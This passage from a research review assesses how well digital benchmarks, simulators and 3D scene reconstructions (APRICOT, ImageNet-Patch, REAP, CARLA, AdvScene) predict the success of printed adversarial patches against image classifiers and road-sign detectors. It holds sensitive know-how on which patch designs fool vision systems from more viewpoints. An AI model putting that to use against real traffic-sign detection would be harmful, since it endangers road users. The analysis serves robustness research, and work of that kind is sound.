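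Selection of examples affects the positive results most. The pictures in the April 2026 study could be typical or the best of many, and the longest run in a video is by definition its most favourable stretch. Hartnett and colleagues also searched for any frame in which a patch worked, so their finding none is more informative. Researchers may also prefer one outcome. A team proposing a new printed patch benefits from a strong result in print, while a team proposing a projector benefits from a weak one. There is less reason to suspect Du and colleagues of this, because they reported that their own new design, the strips around the car, did worse than the roof patch once printed.

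## Benchmarks, simulators and reconstructed scenes as substitutes for printing

Printed tests are costly and hard to compare, so several teams have built shared tests that let others skip some or all of the work. A tester can rely on these substitutes only if their results predict how a printed patch would perform. Ideally they would predict its success rate, but predicting only which patch or model would do better is still useful.

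### Reusable photographs of printed patches

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) provides 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. Each patch is meant to make one of three detectors report an object that isn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. The researchers printed the patches about 25 cm wide on matte card, and 20 volunteers photographed them with their phones in public places, varying the distance, angle and setting. For comparison, the researchers pasted each patch into 15 pictures from COCO, a standard set of photographs of everyday objects.

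The table shows how often each detector reported the intended object when attacked with its own patches. The third column gives a recalculated digital rate, explained below.

| Detector | Digital, as published | Digital, with the photographs' mix of sizes | Photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| SSD | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| RetinaNet | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Most of the effect disappears between the published digital and printed rates, but printing may not be the only cause, because the patches also differed in size. The pasted patches covered 5% to 25% of the picture, while the photographed ones typically covered about 2%. In 333 of the 344 photographs of Faster R-CNN's patches, the patch filled less than a tenth of the image, and pasted patches of that size succeeded only 7% of the time. The third column shows what the digital rates would have been if the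 digital test had contained the same proportions of small, medium and large patches as the photographs.

With this correction, SSD's patches worked as well in print as in software, and Faster R-CNN's worked better. Only RetinaNet's patches still did worse in print, where their success rate fell by more than half. The corrected rates are rough, since the 7% is seven successes in 100 images. The correction is also incomplete, because even the smallest pasted patches were larger than most of the photographed ones. Still, patch size probably explains most of the published drop.

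Size does not explain the drop in a looser measure, which counts any detection that roughly coincides with the patch, whatever its label. For Faster R-CNN, this rate was 0.89 in software and 0.43 in the photographs, and correcting for size lowers the software rate only to 0.80. However, the looser measure is weaker evidence of the optimised pattern's effect. Detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, so any colourful square or disc might have had some of the same effect.

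Braunegg and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop a patch in software with some confidence that it will work in print. Their published success rates support this moderately well. Across the nine pairings of a detector with patches made for it or for another detector, the digital and photographed rates correlate at about 0.5 for the intended label and 0.76 for any label.

Since the prints already exist, *APRICOT* is most useful for testing new detectors and defences, and can't be used to test a new patch. A low success rate on a new detector is weak evidence of robustness, because the patches were optimised against three older models and may not transfer.

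Braunegg and colleagues trained one defence, a patch detector, only on pictures with digitally pasted patches, and it reached an average precision of 0.94 on the photographs of printed patches. Training with patches of random noise gave practically the same result, so the detector could apparently rely on shape and colour without recognising features specific to an attack. *Segment and Complete* (2021) later added hand-drawn outlines of the patches to the photographs, so researchers can also check whether a defence finds a patch's exact area.

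### Ninety photographs of three objects

In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) published ready-made patches for testing image classifiers. They optimised ten patches against three classifiers at once, each to produce a different wrong label, and pasted each patch into 5,000 photographs, where it covers about 5% of the picture. Anyone can test a new classifier on the resulting 50,000 images without computing a patch. Kimhi and colleagues used the same ten patches in their study of placement, which required more than 100 million predictions and would have been impossible with prints.

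The journal version by Pintor, Angioni and Sotgiu (2023) adds a test of printed patches. The researchers photographed the ten patches on a joystick, a sandal and a lemon, in three positions each, and ran 15 classifiers on the 90 photographs. The table gives averages of their per-classifier results.

| Classifiers | Intended label, digital | Intended label, printed | Loss of accuracy, digital | Loss of accuracy, printed |
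|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three used in the optimisation | 43% | 23% | 45 points | 24 points |
| The twelve others | 4% | 6% | 19 points | 28 points |

In tests by Pintor and colleagues, both measures fell by about half when the patches were printed, but only for the three classifiers used in the optimisation. For the other twelve, the printed patches did at least as well as the digital ones on average. The researchers write that the printed patches were less effective and suggest printing quality and light as reasons, but poor printing can't explain an increase. A more likely reason for the increase is that the printed patches sat on the objects and hid part of them. The researchers report no test with a blank printed patch, which would have shown how much this mattered.

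The digital test ranked the classifiers well. The correlation between digital and printed success is 0.89 across all 15 classifiers and 0.63 across the twelve not used in the optimisation. But the check used only three objects, so a classifier that has trouble with lemons loses up to a third of its accuracy even without a patch. Accuracy on the clean photographs ranged from 31% to 100%. The check is therefore fair evidence that the digital ranking carries over to print, but it doesn't reliably show the size of any loss.

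### Patches fitted to 14,651 real signs

REAP, the road-sign benchmark of Hingun and colleagues, applies digital patches to real signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. To work out how a patch would look on each sign, software traced the sign's outline, fitted a polygon or an ellipse to it, and located four reference points. Those points determine the perspective transformation that maps a flat drawing of the sign onto the sign in the photograph, and the same transformation places the patch. Triangular signs provide only three points, which is enough for tilt and stretching but not for full perspective. The researchers checked all the results by eye.

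The software also calculates the lighting adjustment $\alpha P + \beta$ from the sign itself. It sets $\beta$ to the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values and $\alpha$ to the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If the 20th and 80th percentiles are 0.15 and 0.55 on a sign in shade, then $\beta$ is 0.15 and $\alpha$ is 0.40. Black in the patch becomes 0.15 and white becomes 0.55, so the patch has less than half of its original contrast.

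Hingun and colleagues compared this method with a common, simpler one, in which software pastes a drawing of a sign with the patch on it at a random place in a photograph and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over 11 shapes and sizes of sign. The small patch is 10 by 10 inches (25 by 25 cm), and the large one is two rectangles of 10 by 20 inches each.

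| Detector | Small patch, drawn signs | Small patch, REAP | Large patch, drawn signs | Large patch, REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

Lighting accounts for a good part of the difference. When the researchers switched off the lighting adjustment in REAP, success with the small patch rose by 14 percentage points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF. Replacing full perspective with simple shifting and resizing had a much smaller effect. The rest of the gap may come from other differences between the drawn signs and real ones, or from the researchers optimising separate patches for each test.

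They also conclude that success on the drawn signs does not predict success in REAP, even as a ranking. Their results for the small patch are less discouraging, because a tester could have learned from the drawings which signs were hard to attack, though not which of the others were easiest. On both detectors for which they list every kind of sign, upside-down triangles and large diamonds were the hardest to attack in both tests. But with YOLOF, seven kinds of drawn sign had a success rate of 100%, and their rates in REAP ranged from 25% to 89%.

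To check REAP's realism, the researchers photographed 11 signs in four scenes, each with and without a patch, and then added the patch to the clean photographs in software. Applying full perspective to the patch, rather than shifting and resizing it, reduced the error in its corner positions by about a third. The best lighting method gave an average brightness error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. This slightly understates the error, because the researchers chose the 20% setting by trying several on the same 44 pairs of photographs.

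This choice also affects the benchmark's results. YOLOF's mAP under attack was 0.42 with the 5% setting, 0.47 with 20% and 0.50 with 30%. An error in estimating the light can therefore change a score by several points, even when every patch is placed correctly.

REAP is still an overlay test because it adds patches to images digitally instead of printing them. Its formula applies one contrast and one brightness to the whole patch, so it can't reproduce a shadow across half of a sign, a glossy reflection or a printer's colour errors. It also draws the patch over any branch in front of the sign. Most importantly, its realism check compared corners and pixel values but did not compare attack success. The benchmark is good evidence that simpler overlays exaggerate the threat to road signs, but how often its patches would succeed in print is unknown.

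### What a simulator can and can't predict

A simulator such as CARLA gives the tester more control over the camera, weather, light and traffic than any printed test can. Hingun and colleagues agree, but object that varied scenes take a lot of work to build and are much less realistic than photographs. Yuan and Zhang add that a simulated street may not correspond to any real place where somebody could put up a patch.

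A prediction from a simulator depends on two assumptions. The first is that the victim model responds to rendered scenes much as it does to photographs, but Nesti and colleagues had to retrain their segmentation models before they worked well in CARLA. The second is that the patch's effect in the simulator carries over to print. On CARLA's billboards, patches made without random transformations lost almost all of the advantage they had as flat overlays. A similar loss in print is plausible, but nobody has checked, because the researchers printed only a patch made with those transformations.

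Ji and colleagues tested stop-sign patches both in simulation and in print, which allows a partial check of simulated views in general. Their AngleRoCL method helped in both tests. However, the improved NDDA patches did slightly better than the improved MAGIC ones in simulation, while the MAGIC patches were well ahead in print. The two tests also differed in their patches and scenes, so the comparison is only weak evidence for or against the reliability of simulated views.

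### Rebuilding a real scene from photographs

AdvScene, which Yuan and Zhang published in May 2026, is designed to combine the control of a simulator with a real place. The tester first photographs a patch-free scene from many positions. Software turns the photographs into a three-dimensional model using Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. The software can then render the scene from positions where nobody took a photograph.

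Next, the tester picks one photograph, called the anchor view, and optimises a patch for it. Adding the patch to the three-dimensional model is the difficult step, because only the anchor view shows what the patched object should look like. Many arrangements of blobs, such as a patch floating in front of the object, would look right from that view but wrong from the side. AdvScene recolours the blobs on the object's surface and adds smaller ones for the pattern's fine detail. It keeps the new blobs close to a plane fitted to the surface and penalises any change outside the patch when the scene is rendered from other positions.

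To test the method, Yuan and Zhang built models of seven scenes, each with one object: a laptop, a binder, a book, an envelope or one of three road signs. They printed each patch, attached it to the object and took about 305 photographs per scene. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the AdvScene model from the same place. They also made a flat overlay for each position by warping the patch to match the view and pasting it onto a render of the clean scene. The only victim model was a vision transformer image classifier, and an attack succeeded only if the classifier output the intended wrong label.

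| Distance | Angle | Printed | Flat overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
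| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Yuan and Zhang define consistency as 100% minus the difference between the rendered and printed success rates. Over all the photographs, consistency is 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for the flat overlays. By that measure, even the overlays look like a good substitute for printing.

Overlays can look accurate on average because their errors cancel. They predicted too much success in two of the eight groups, both of which were views from under a metre away at angles of 15 degrees or more. They predicted too little in the other six, including all three groups of frontal views. The overlay rate was 12.55 points too low in close frontal views and 59.66 points too high in close views from 45 degrees or more. A tester who took five close frontal photographs for every close one from 45 degrees or more would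 find that the average overlay rate differed from the actual rate by only about half a point, and might conclude that overlays were almost perfect.

With each group weighted equally, the mean absolute error was 19.0 points for the overlays and 6.3 for AdvScene. AdvScene was clearly more accurate, but its typical error was much larger than the 0.70 points in the bottom row.

Even when the two success rates agree within a group, the print and the render may have fooled the classifier in different views. If the print succeeded in one half of the views and the render in the other half, both rates would be 50% and the consistency would be 100%. The researchers had matched pairs of images, so they could have reported how often the two outcomes agreed, but they give only the rates for each group.

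### Why close oblique views went wrong

Yuan and Zhang say the overlays fail in close oblique views because a flat overlay keeps a front-facing appearance that a real patch would lose. This can't be the whole explanation, because the software warped each overlay to suit the view, and foreshortening at a given angle is nearly the same at any distance. Yet at 45 degrees or more, the printed patches succeeded in 0.19% of views from under a metre and 66.89% of views from one to three metres, and the overlays underestimated success at the longer range.

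The groups may contain different objects. Each of the seven objects had its own patch, and a patch that works from the side on a large sign may fail on a book. The researchers don't list the objects in each group. Even a single success would need more than 500 photographs to give a rate of 0.19%, so that rate is unlikely to be a fluke of a few pictures. But those photographs could come from one or two scenes. AdvScene reproduced both the near-zero rate and the high one, so its three-dimensional models captured whatever caused the difference.

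The comparison also gives indirect evidence about printing. AdvScene does not simulate ink or paper, and its renders use the patch colours from the digital file. If printing had weakened these patches much, they should have succeeded more often in the renders than in the photographs. Within 3 m, they succeeded more often in the renders for three groups and less often for the other three, and the differences were about five percentage points at most. For these patches and this classifier, the viewpoint seems to have mattered much more than the printer, although errors in the reconstruction could have hidden a modest loss from printing. The researchers had also penalised unprintable colours when they made the patches.

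### Three metres and beyond

At longer distances, AdvScene overestimated the printed patches' success by a factor of about 1.7. The flat overlays underestimated it by a slightly smaller margin. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or the estimated camera position have more effect at these distances because the object fills fewer pixels. They treat the comparison as a calibration and say they base their later conclusions on near and medium distances.

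They applied AdvScene to 28 scenes with traffic signs recorded by Waymo's cars and to 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from many sides. A camera on a car is rarely within 3 m of a roadside sign, so most of the driving scenes are probably outside the range where the method matched the prints. The driving tests also measured whether two detectors failed to detect the sign, whereas the check against prints used only a classifier. Neither collection's success rates were checked against photographs of printed patches.

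The general pattern is more credible than the rates. In the CO3D scenes, attacks that aimed for a particular label worked best near the anchor view and weakened quickly as the camera moved around the object, turned away or changed its distance. Tilting the camera sideways made less difference, because the patch kept its size and stayed on the same part of the object. In the driving scenes, the decline was uneven between directions of camera movement, because a car passes a sign on one side and only moving the camera one way makes the sign more oblique. The two detectors also stopped detecting the sign under different conditions, even with the same changes of view.

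### Which patches worked from more views

Yuan and Zhang used the CO3D scenes to compare ways of making a patch. Patches optimised without random transformations had almost no effect away from the anchor view. Mild transformations helped a little. Strong ones, mainly the geometric changes, substantially widened the range of effective views, but even stronger ones brought no consistent gain. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at long distances and oblique angles. Round and square patches did about equally well.

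The other common components had little effect. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels helped slightly near the anchor distance, limiting the overall strength of the pattern did almost no harm, and changing the weight of the non-printability score made no systematic difference. This last result does not show whether the score helps in print, because AdvScene does not simulate printing. Its renders keep unprintable colours, so any benefit of avoiding them could appear only in photographs of printed patches.

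The researchers also moved patches between scenes, for example from a book in one room to a book in another. Success fell nearly to the rate without any patch. AdvScene's results therefore describe patches fitted to one object in one place, and a universal patch could work from a quite different range of views.
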